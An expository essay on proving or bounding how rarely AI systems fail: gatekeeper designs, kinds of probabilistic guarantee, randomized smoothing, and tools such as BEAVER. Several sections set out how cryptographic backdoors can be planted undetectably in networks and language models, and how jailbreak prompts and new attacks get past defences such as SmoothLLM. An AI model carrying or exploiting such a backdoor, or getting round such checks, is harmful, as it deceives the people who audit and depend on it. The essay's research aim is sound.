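The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. Its founding document, Dalrymple's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2023), predicted that people would eventually build auditable models of "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". In the first programme thesis, published in early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees.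 It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper, a component that checks its outputs before they take effect.

AI then advanced faster than ARIA expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general frontier models would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for formal modelling and proof.

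In the second thesis, written as programme director in May 2026, Ammann also judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs, and let people steer and audit that work. It will apply them first to cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

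Ammann hopes to extend the tools later to energy systems, medical devices and supply chains. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as climate or epidemic models, the aim may have to change from proving correctness to checking consistency. The thesis lists dozens of possible applications, but chatbots are not among them. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge its results.

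### What cheap proofs change

Proofs about software have required so much human effort that engineers have reserved them for small, critical components. If AI systems can write proofs with little human help, the company could verify the assistant's parser, display and log reader as well as its action interface, and verify them again whenever the code changes. This would shrink the trusted base and make it more realistic for a device to refuse all unverified software, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

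Someone still has to choose what to prove. Tegmark's success rates are for tasks in which the AI system received a specification. Dickson argues that AI will help much less with modelling and specification, where many of the hardest problems lie, than with proving. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with modelling and specification by drafting parts of a model and finding counterexamples, but wants human experts to audit the result. An audit is needed because a proof can succeed even when the specification is flawed, as in Moon and Varshney's experiment, where an AI model wrote a safety property about a list that was always empty.

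In a 2026 thesis, Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme includes research on how the people a system affects could deliberate about which risks to accept, a question that a theorem prover cannot settle.

The company could easily prove that the assistant's display never executes a reply, but it could not prove that replies never mislead an engineer, because nobody has formally defined that property. The company could replace free text with templates that the software fills from its own records, such as the time of the last restart. If it keeps free text, it will need a checker that labels replies as acceptable or harmful. A learned checker will miss some harm, as a later section discusses. Even with a perfect checker, the company could probably prove only that harmful replies are rare.

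## What "provably rare" can mean

A proof that harmful replies are rare could show that they are rare on average over all the tickets the company receives, or rare on each ticket. The difference matters when an attacker writes some of the tickets.

### Why language models force the weaker claim

Because the softmax never gives a token zero probability, a language model that samples at temperature 1 without masking can produce any text within its length limit. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, always turns the word "the" into a single token, so the training data can never contain it as "t" followed by "he". The model still gives the two-token version a positive probability, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

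If the permitted set R excludes even one text that the model can produce, the claim that every output lies in R is false. Suppose a forbidden reply is 20 tokens long. A model that gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a million produces the reply with probability 10⁻¹²⁰, which in practice means never. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.9 produces it about 12% of the time. The worst-case claim is false for both models, but a bound on the probability can distinguish them.

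Some samplers, such as the top-k and nucleus methods described in *Sparse Text Generation* (2020), set the probabilities of less likely tokens to zero. But they choose those tokens based on the model's probabilities, not the specification, so they keep a forbidden token if a prompt injection makes it probable.

Masking and redrawing both follow the specification. In redrawing, software draws whole outputs until a checker accepts one. Vieira and colleagues point out that this preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs but takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that a single draw is permitted. Both methods need a checker that recognises every forbidden output. Nobody has such a checker for replies that mislead an engineer, so the company has to accept some positive probability of failure.

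### Five different claims

Let q(x) be the probability, over the model's random draws, that its output on input x lies outside R. One good answer reveals little about q(x). *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) observes that a model can refuse a request while still giving a non-negligible probability to harmful continuations of the same prompt. The sampler's settings also affect q(x). In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one prompt and found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

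Let D be the input distribution, so that D(x) is the probability that the next input is x. People who call failures rare may be making any of the last four claims in this table:

| Claim | What it states | What is random | Who may choose the input | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | The output is in R for every x in X and every random draw | Nothing | Anyone, within X | The proof describes the deployed system |
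| Per-input guarantee | q(x) ≤ ε for every x in X | The model's draws | Anyone, within X, who cannot predict the draws | Also that the draws are random |
| Average-case guarantee | The average of q(x) over D is at most ε | The input and the model's draws | Nobody, because inputs have to come from D | Also that real inputs follow D |
| Statistical guarantee | A per-input or average-case bound, inferred from samples at confidence level 1 − δ | Also the test samples | As for the inferred bound | Also that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution |
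| Estimate | q(x), or its average over D, is about some number | Depends on the method | As for the estimated quantity | The method's error is small |

Two versions of the operations assistant show how the average-case and per-input guarantees differ. One version fails with probability one in a million on every ticket. The other always fails on tickets that contain a certain phrase, which make up one in a million of the usual tickets, and never fails on the rest. Both have an average failure probability of one in a million. An attacker who learns the phrase can make the second version fail every time, but no choice of ticket makes the first more likely to fail.

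A statistical guarantee has a second number, δ, which limits how often the testing procedure gives a false bound, whereas ε limits how often the system fails. If a company tests many models at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), up to about 1% of its bounds may be false, and the confidence level alone does not limit how far off they are. A bound of one in a billion at 99% confidence is therefore much weaker than a proof of one in a billion. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticizes practical guarantees of this kind for ending up as the probability of a probability of a probability.

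Sampling can support an average-case bound if the company draws its test tickets from D. It can also support a bound on q(x) for one fixed ticket, which is the problem Nazeri and colleagues study. But like any other form of testing, it cannot establish a per-input guarantee for all tickets.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method for estimating the probability of harmful outputs and recommends it as a guide to deployment decisions. Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. An estimate can be accurate and useful without one, but anyone who relies on it needs another reason to believe that its error is small.

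### How the claims are related

A worst-case guarantee implies a per-input guarantee. If no draw produces a forbidden output, q(x) is zero for every x, which is below any ε.

A per-input guarantee implies an average-case guarantee for every input distribution on X, since an average of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε. Conversely, if the average is at most ε for every distribution, it is at most ε for the distribution that always gives the input x. That average is q(x), so q(x) is at most ε. A per-input guarantee is therefore equivalent to an average-case guarantee that holds for every distribution, which is why it still applies when an attacker chooses the inputs.

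An average-case guarantee for one particular D says much less about a single input. The average is the sum of D(x)q(x) over all inputs, and none of these terms is negative, so each term is at most ε. Dividing by D(x) gives:

q(x) ≤ ε/D(x).

Suppose ε is one in a million. If a standard complaint about invoices makes up one in 10,000 tickets, the assistant fails on it at most 1% of the time. If a ticket makes up one in a million or fewer, the bound is 100% or more, so it guarantees nothing. Almost any long ticket that an attacker writes from scratch is this rare.

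The same argument works for groups of tickets. If one in a thousand tickets contains an injected instruction, the assistant fails on at most 0.1% of those tickets on average. This bound covers only the attacks already in D, in the proportions in which they occur there.

For a deterministic network, a per-input guarantee with any ε below 1 is a worst-case guarantee. The network either fails on x or does not, so q(x) is 0 or 1, and a guarantee that it is below 1 means it is 0. The same is true of a language model under greedy decoding. If someone claims that a deterministic classifier rarely fails, the randomness must come from the inputs or the test.

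### Rare errors that are easy to find

Researchers first proposed average-case guarantees for settings without attackers. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) considered local robustness too weak because it covers only the neighbourhoods of selected inputs. They considered robustness everywhere too strong for most real networks. They proposed drawing pairs of nearby inputs from D and requiring that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the two outputs differ by at most k times as much as the inputs. Their companion paper, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argues that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. This is sensible for a sensor on a remote weather station, but less so for a system that receives messages from strangers.

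Another average-case measure is the violation rate. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the number of inputs that break a property divided by the number of inputs the property covers. In the paper's small example, a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimal places. Of the 10,201 possible pairs, 8,951 break the property, a violation rate of 87.7%. This is also the probability of failure if D is uniform, meaning that every pair is equally likely.

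Real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed. An aircraft spends most of its time far from other aircraft, and almost no random string of characters is a plausible support ticket. A violation rate can therefore be much higher or lower than the failure rate in use. The violation rate gives a worst-case guarantee only when it is too small to allow a single failure, which in the example means less than one in 10,201. For inputs as long as a support ticket, nobody could establish by sampling that the rate is small enough to rule out every failure.

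Even when D is exactly right and errors are extremely rare, an attacker may find them close to ordinary inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. They then moved points along their sphere in directions that increased the network's error. On the inner sphere, they found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

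For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues proved that every network with errors has this problem to some degree. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error in n dimensions is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In 500 dimensions, an error share of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Making errors 100,000 times rarer increases it only to about 0.23. The spheres are artificial, and the theorem does not carry over directly to photographs or text. A simpler network with unlimited training data also learned the task perfectly, so such errors are not inevitable. But the experiment shows that a negligible average failure rate does not stop an attacker who can search.

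Language models may have a similar weakness. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a simplified mathematical framework, that prompts can trigger any behaviour a model has a positive probability of showing, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. Real models need not satisfy the framework's assumptions, but the result is consistent with the fact that users keep finding prompts that get round safety training. In the terms used here, q(x) can be tiny for every usual ticket and close to 1 for one that an attacker spent a week writing.

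### A backdoor that only its maker can use

Cryptography makes it possible to build a network that has a negligible average failure rate but that one person can make fail at will. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a network for approving loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved later.

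It uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can compute a valid signature for any message. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the secret key. The firm treats each application as three parts: the main content w, a bit y that encodes an answer, and a string σ of n bits. If h is the honest network, the firm delivers a network h′ that works as follows:

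- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), h′ gives the answer encoded by y.
- Otherwise, h′ gives the same answer as h.

A neural network can check the signature because it can implement any logic circuit. To get an application approved, the firm sets y to "approve", signs the application, and hides the signature in details that nobody examines, such as the last digits of the requested amounts. This changes at most n + 1 bits.

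Suppose a failure means approving an application that h would reject. Under the usual distribution of applications, h′ fails only if an application happens to contain a valid signature. If this were more than negligibly likely, anyone could forge a signature by generating ordinary applications and checking each with the public key. A secure signature scheme prevents this, so the average-case guarantee holds with a negligible ε. A simpler version replaces the signature with a secret pattern of n bits. With 256 bits, the probability that a random pattern matches a given application is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

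The firm can still cause a failure whenever it likes. A signed application x′ is so improbable under D that ε/D(x′) gives no useful bound on q(x′). A per-input guarantee would require q(x′) to be at most ε, but h′ is deterministic and fails on x′, so q(x′) is 1. The guarantee is therefore false for every ε below 1, and no sound method could certify it for this network.

Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the bank cannot find the backdoor by testing, because without the secret key no efficient procedure can find even one input on which h and h′ differ. Similarly, the company might buy a language model that behaves well until a ticket's reference number contains a valid signature. Its engineers could write hostile tickets for years without triggering the backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues,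 2024) extends the theory to language models, assuming a method for hiding messages in ordinary text, and describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but for certain networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect even from the weights. An efficient, sound verifier can therefore certify almost none of the honestly trained networks of this type as free of such failures. Because it is sound, it never certifies a backdoored network, so if it certified more of the honest ones, its results could be used to detect the backdoors.

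*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with some conditions on the later layers. The honest and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so no algorithm can reliably distinguish them, however much computing power it has. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output hardly changes, which could hide a dangerous input from a detector. Honest networks also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can feasibly find them. A per-input guarantee against these pairs would be false for both kinds of network, because the pairs exist whether or not anyone can find them.

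Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions that hide the backdoor from someone who has the weights. An attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides, so the key gives no real advantage. The signature backdoor does not have this problem if the original network is robust.

The bank could try to prevent a planted backdoor by checking the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the firm prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm with random numbers supplied by the bank. This would stop the firm from tampering with the random numbers, which is enough to plant some of the backdoors. It would not rule out failures in an honestly trained network.

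### Randomised smoothing

Averaging over random noise can turn a statement about most inputs into one about every input in a small region. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any image classifier f. Given an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often to copies of x with random normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.

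Suppose there are two classes, and f gives "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker changes the image by δ, a list of changes to its pixel values with total length ‖δ‖. The change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues show that the shift does most damage if f separates the classes by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the share of "cat" after the shift is

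Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so g still returns "cat" for every such change. If p is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the limit is about 1.16. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or alter 100 values by about 25 each on a 0 to 255 scale.

The same measurement means much less for f, because even if f is right on 99% of noisy copies, an attacker can still look for an image among the other 1%. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes the proportion of errors in a neighbourhood from whether it contains any. Smoothing makes the proportion sufficient for a guarantee by replacing f with a classifier whose answer depends on the whole neighbourhood.

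For the ideal g, the result is a worst-case guarantee that the answer stays the same within a certain distance of one image, though the answer may be wrong. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates a lower bound on p from random noisy copies of the image, which makes the certificate a statistical guarantee. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between the number of samples, the probability of wrongly certifying an image, and the probability of failing to certify a robust one.

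Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, it works for networks far too large for methods that analyse weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of images against changes of length up to 0.5. The same smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. For changes of length up to 3, the certified share fell to 12%.

Smoothing can also neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, since a few triggering inputs are outnumbered by the noisy copies around them. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only if the trigger changes the input by less than the smoothing covers. A firm that knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change and use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. More noise would cover larger changes but make the classifier less accurate.

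Text has no obvious equivalent of slightly altering a pixel. SmoothLLM adapts the method to language models by making several copies of a prompt, randomly changing some characters in each, and taking a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. Its original certificate relies on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero.

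They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and fit a curve to their experiments to choose k. For one attack method on Llama 2, changing six characters brought the attack's fitted success rate below 5%, and they conclude that ten copies are typically enough for the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time. A theorem gives the vote count, but the 5% is an estimate from the attacks they tried. A second method, which rewords the whole request, would need a larger k. An attacker could also invent a third that works however many characters change, and the certificate would not cover it.

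## Computing sound bounds on the probability of failure

Once the company accepts that its assistant will sometimes fail, it needs to know how often. Sound lower and upper bounds are numbers that the true failure probability must lie between. For small networks with a known input distribution, tools can compute both bounds by dividing up the inputs. Language models have too many inputs for that, so researchers either fix one prompt and explore the possible answers, or sample answers and accept some chance that the bound is false.

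### Splitting the inputs into boxes

The small network from earlier computes the distance y between two inputs. Suppose both inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an output above 0.5 counts as a failure. A tool cuts the square of possible inputs into 16 equal boxes and uses interval propagation to bound y in each.

In the ten boxes on or next to the diagonal where the inputs are equal, y is at most 0.5, so the network never fails. In the two boxes farthest from the diagonal, y is above 0.5 everywhere except at one corner point, which has probability zero, so the network fails there with probability 1. In the other four boxes, y can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, so the tool cannot classify them as safe or failing.

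Each box has a probability of 1/16. The failure probability is at least 2/16, or 12.5%, because the network fails throughout two boxes. It is at most 6/16, or 37.5%, because the network might also fail throughout the four undecided boxes. Cutting each undecided box into four narrows the range to between 18.75% and 31.25%, and further cuts bring both bounds closer to the true value of 25%.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) applies this method to larger networks, using linear bounds in place of intervals. At each step, the tool works on the undecided boxes with the highest probability. The inputs can follow any distribution for which the tool can compute the probability of a box. The bounds are valid whenever the tool stops, and they converge to the true probability if inputs exactly on the boundary between success and failure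 have probability zero. The proof ignores rounding errors in the probabilities.

Boetius and colleagues tested the tool on the five-input ACAS Xu networks, using a desktop computer without a graphics processor. For one network, the tool bounded the share of inputs that violate a property between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and narrowed the range to between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An earlier tool had taken almost nine hours to compute the exact figure, 1.43%. For another network, whose true violation rate is 0.15%, the upper bound after an hour was 0.29%.

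Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts more carefully. They run the network on sample points, keep mostly those whose outputs are close to the limit, and use them to guess where the boundary lies. They use the samples only to choose where to cut, and a sound method then checks each box, so a bad guess slows the computation but doesn't make the bounds false. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the gap between the two bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after at most six and a half minutes. A basic branch-and-bound method did not finish within two hours on any of them.

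The number of inputs affects running time more than the number of neurons does. Boetius and colleagues checked the fairness of networks that predict a person's income from census data. With four inputs, increasing the number of neurons from 10 to 10,000 hardly changed the running time, although the larger networks were no better at the task and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries. With 10 neurons, increasing the number of inputs from seven to eight raised the running time from under half an hour to over an hour. Li and colleagues tested a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the worst of four cases, the upper and lower bounds were still 65 percentage points apart when the tool stopped.

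The dimension of the boundary explains much of this. In the two-input example the boundary consists of lines, so halving the gap doubled the number of undecided boxes from four to eight. With nine inputs the boundary is an eight-dimensional surface, and halving the gap in the same way multiplies the number of boxes along it by about 2⁸, or 256. A support ticket has thousands of inputs, so the multiplier could be far larger.

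### Why exact counting is hard

Computing the failure probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Suppose we turn one of the 3-SAT puzzles described earlier, with n true-or-false variables, into a network with n inputs. We set each input independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and call it a failure when the inputs solve the puzzle. The failure probability is then the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so anyone who can compute it exactly can count the solutions.

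Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A formula such as "(a and b) or (b and not c) or (a and d)" is true whenever any one of its bracketed parts is true. Counting all the solutions is harder because many of them make several parts true at once, and for long formulas of this kind the problem is #P-hard too.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem*, the 2023 paper that defined the violation rate, proved this hardness for uniform inputs. Boetius and colleagues point out that the result does not determine which problems people can solve in practice. A company also rarely needs an exact answer, and if an error of a percentage point is acceptable, sampling is an easy way to get one. But an approximation is still hard to compute if its error must be proportional to the true value, because it would have to distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one, and so decide whether the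 puzzle has a solution.

### What clean samples prove

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) gives up certainty to get around this hardness. Its tool looks for boxes of inputs on which a network behaves as required. It runs the network on n random points from each candidate box and keeps the box only if every point passes. If the network behaved as required on less than a share R of the box, the probability of all n points passing would be below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to δ, the accepted chance of wrongly keeping such a box, gives n = ln δ / ln R. For R = 99% and δ = 5%, n rounds up to 299 points, regardless of the network's size or number of inputs.

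Because the size of the network drops out, the same calculation works for a language model. Suppose the engineers run n independent trials and find no failures. If the failure probability were ε, this would happen with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

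A thousand clean trials on fresh tickets from D therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the assistant fails at most 0.3% of the time. A million clean trials reduce the bound to three in a million. Cutting the chance of a false bound from 5% to one in a billion raises the million-trial bound only to about 21 in a million, but making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials.

When some trials fail, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For k failures in n trials and a confidence level of 1 − δ, its upper end is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ/2. Its lower end is the failure probability at which k or more would occur with probability δ/2. One failure in a million trials gives a 95% interval from 0.025 to 5.6 per million. With no failures, the lower end is zero. Nazeri and colleagues still use δ/2 rather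 than δ for the upper end, which gives about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

These formulas assume that the engineers fix the number of trials in advance. If they correct the model after a failure and rerun it on the same tickets, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because they have fitted the model to the test.

### BEAVER

Sampling uses only the model's outputs. A developer who runs the model can also read the probability of each next token, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of any answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) uses these probabilities to compute bounds on the probability of failure that hold with certainty for a given prompt.

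A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens: "wait", "delete" and a marker that ends the answer. The checker rejects any answer containing "delete". At the start of an answer, the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.7, "delete" 0.1 and the end marker 0.2. After "wait", the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. After "wait wait", they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible texts. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished text, runs the network on it once (a forward pass), and adds a branch for each possible next token:

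| Text the network runs on | Permitted so far | Forbidden so far | Unresolved | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Empty text | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.100 to 0.800 |
| "wait" | 0.620 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.170 to 0.380 |
| "wait wait" | 0.788 | 0.191 | 0.021 | 0.191 to 0.212 |

After the first pass, the empty answer is complete and permitted, with probability 0.2. Any text starting with "delete" is forbidden, so BEAVER can discard that whole branch, which has probability 0.1. Texts starting with "wait" have the remaining probability of 0.7. The second pass divides this into 0.42 for the complete answer "wait", 0.07 for texts starting with "wait delete" and 0.21 for texts starting with "wait wait".

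The lower bound on the probability of failure is the total probability of the forbidden texts found so far. The upper bound adds the total probability of the unfinished texts. Both bounds are sound because every possible answer either already has a verdict or continues exactly one unfinished text, and the answers that continue a text have the same total probability as the text itself. Each new verdict reduces the total probability of the unfinished texts, so the range can only narrow.

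BEAVER stops when no unfinished text has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable text first reaches any tolerance in the fewest forward passes, since every method that builds the tree by expanding texts must expand all the unfinished ones above the tolerance. But the tolerance applies to each unfinished text separately, so their total probability can exceed it. In the paper's toy example, where a model writes shell commands, BEAVER reaches a tolerance of 0.08 after eight passes with 0.33 of the probability still unresolved.

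A real vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to 500. It counts the probability of the dropped tokens as unresolved, which keeps the bounds sound.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. An answer failed the privacy task if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the bankrupt company. A C or C++ completion failed the code task if it broke any of 64 security rules. Text failed the toxicity task if Detoxify, a learned classifier, scored it at 0.5 or higher. Each task had 300 prompts, which surrounded a request with instructions meant to draw out a forbidden answer.

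The answers were very short, with at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. The limit on forward passes per prompt was 500 for privacy and 2,500 for the other tasks. A prompt counts as "risky" if BEAVER proved that less than 90% of the probability goes to permitted answers, and "safe" if it proved that at least 90% does. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order.

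| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The standard for "safe" is lenient. A prompt could count as safe even if one reply in twelve failed, and a company would withdraw an assistant that misled its engineers that often. Many prompts also stayed undecided: 6% for privacy, 21% for toxicity and 46% for code. Privacy was easiest because the models put most of their probability on a few addresses, so BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 passes per prompt on average. Prompts in the other two tasks took about two minutes each.

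The bounds are certain only for failure as the checker defines it. If Detoxify fails to flag an insult, BEAVER counts the insult as permitted. The results also apply only to the tested weights, prompts and length caps, with sampling at temperature 1.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampler that draws whole answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The sampler's bounds are also sound, but repeated answers don't tighten them. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampler did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many risky, with about two-thirds of the passes.

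That sampler is a weak baseline for anyone who can accept a confidence level. At a threshold of 90%, 29 sampled answers in a row without a violation are enough to call a prompt safe with 95% confidence, and 197 are enough if the accepted chance of error is one in a billion. BEAVER's certainty is an advantage, but at this threshold an ordinary statistical test comes close to it with a similar amount of computation.

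### From one prompt to a distribution

A developer also wants to know how a model behaves across many prompts. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues define a distribution over 4,096 to 10,000 prompts by combining each of 32 or 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 adversarial contexts. They test a random sample of 300 prompts and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER proves risky.

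For Llama-3.3-70B on code, BEAVER proved 155 of the 300 prompts risky, so at 95% confidence it would prove between 45.9% and 57.4% of the whole collection risky. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so at the same confidence the share that is actually risky is at least 45.9% but could be above 57.4%.

A claim in a model's favour is based on the number of safe prompts instead, and Qwen3-4B had 142 of these on toxicity. By the same formula, one can be 95% confident that on at least 41% of the prompts in the collection, at least 90% of the model's answers are permitted. The statement is sound, but it allows for failure in the confidence level, the share of prompts and the share of answers. It also covers only contexts built from the paper's templates, and an attacker can write others.

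Some models reason before answering, and their reasoning is much too long for BEAVER to explore. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the short answer that follows. For one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others. Because the bounds depend on which reasoning was sampled, any claim about a prompt as a whole is again statistical.

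### Lower bounds on harm

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but look only for harmful answers. They first run the model on harmful and harmless example answers. The difference between its average internal activations on the two groups gives a direction that tends to accompany harmful text. The search then favours partial answers that are probable and whose activations are close to this direction, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds.

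The direction is a heuristic and may be wrong, but the bound is sound anyway. The true probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. Since none of these is negative, the sum over the harmful answers the search finds can't exceed the true probability, though it may be far below it if the search is poor.

This search finds events that sampling would almost never show. For a request that Microsoft's Phi-4 should refuse, a 1,000-token search proved that the probability of a harmful answer is at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1 and at least 8 × 10⁻³² at temperature 0.4. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 28% at temperature 1, with 95% confidence. The true probability at temperature 1 could therefore lie almost anywhere between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 28%.

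A lower bound on the probability of failure can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If the company can tolerate one failure in a million, a lower bound of one in a thousand shows that the model fails too often. A lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough, because the true probability may be far higher. Nazeri and colleagues write that their harmful samples show the model cannot be certified for safety. This is true only if safety means that harm is impossible, and a model sampled without masking can't meet that standard because softmax gives every token a positive probability. The samples are more useful for training, since developers can train the model not to produce them.

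Wadhwa and colleagues implemented this search themselves and ran it on 50 prompts per task for two models, with roughly the budget BEAVER had used. In every case it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, for example, it proved 20 risky and BEAVER proved 47. It could not prove any prompt safe, because its upper bound on the probability of harm is always 100%.

### Why a small upper bound is hard

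To prove that a model fails at most once in a million answers, a tool like BEAVER has to find permitted answers that together make up 99.9999% of the probability. It has to count every answer it has not explored as a failure, even if all of them are harmless.

Proving that an answer is harmless also takes longer than proving that it is harmful. Once an answer contains a forbidden phrase, the tool can count every continuation as a failure, but it has to keep checking after a harmless opening because the next sentence may be forbidden. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely words at each of 32 steps, and every possible answer is permitted. There are about 4.3 billion answers, and the tool would have to check all but about 4,300 of them to prove that the probability of failure is at most one in a million. With 64 steps, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ answers.

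This affected the reasoning models that Wadhwa and colleagues tested. On toxicity, 301 of the reasoning traces sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the answer that followed safe for only one of them. A refusal can take many forms, each too improbable for BEAVER to reach.

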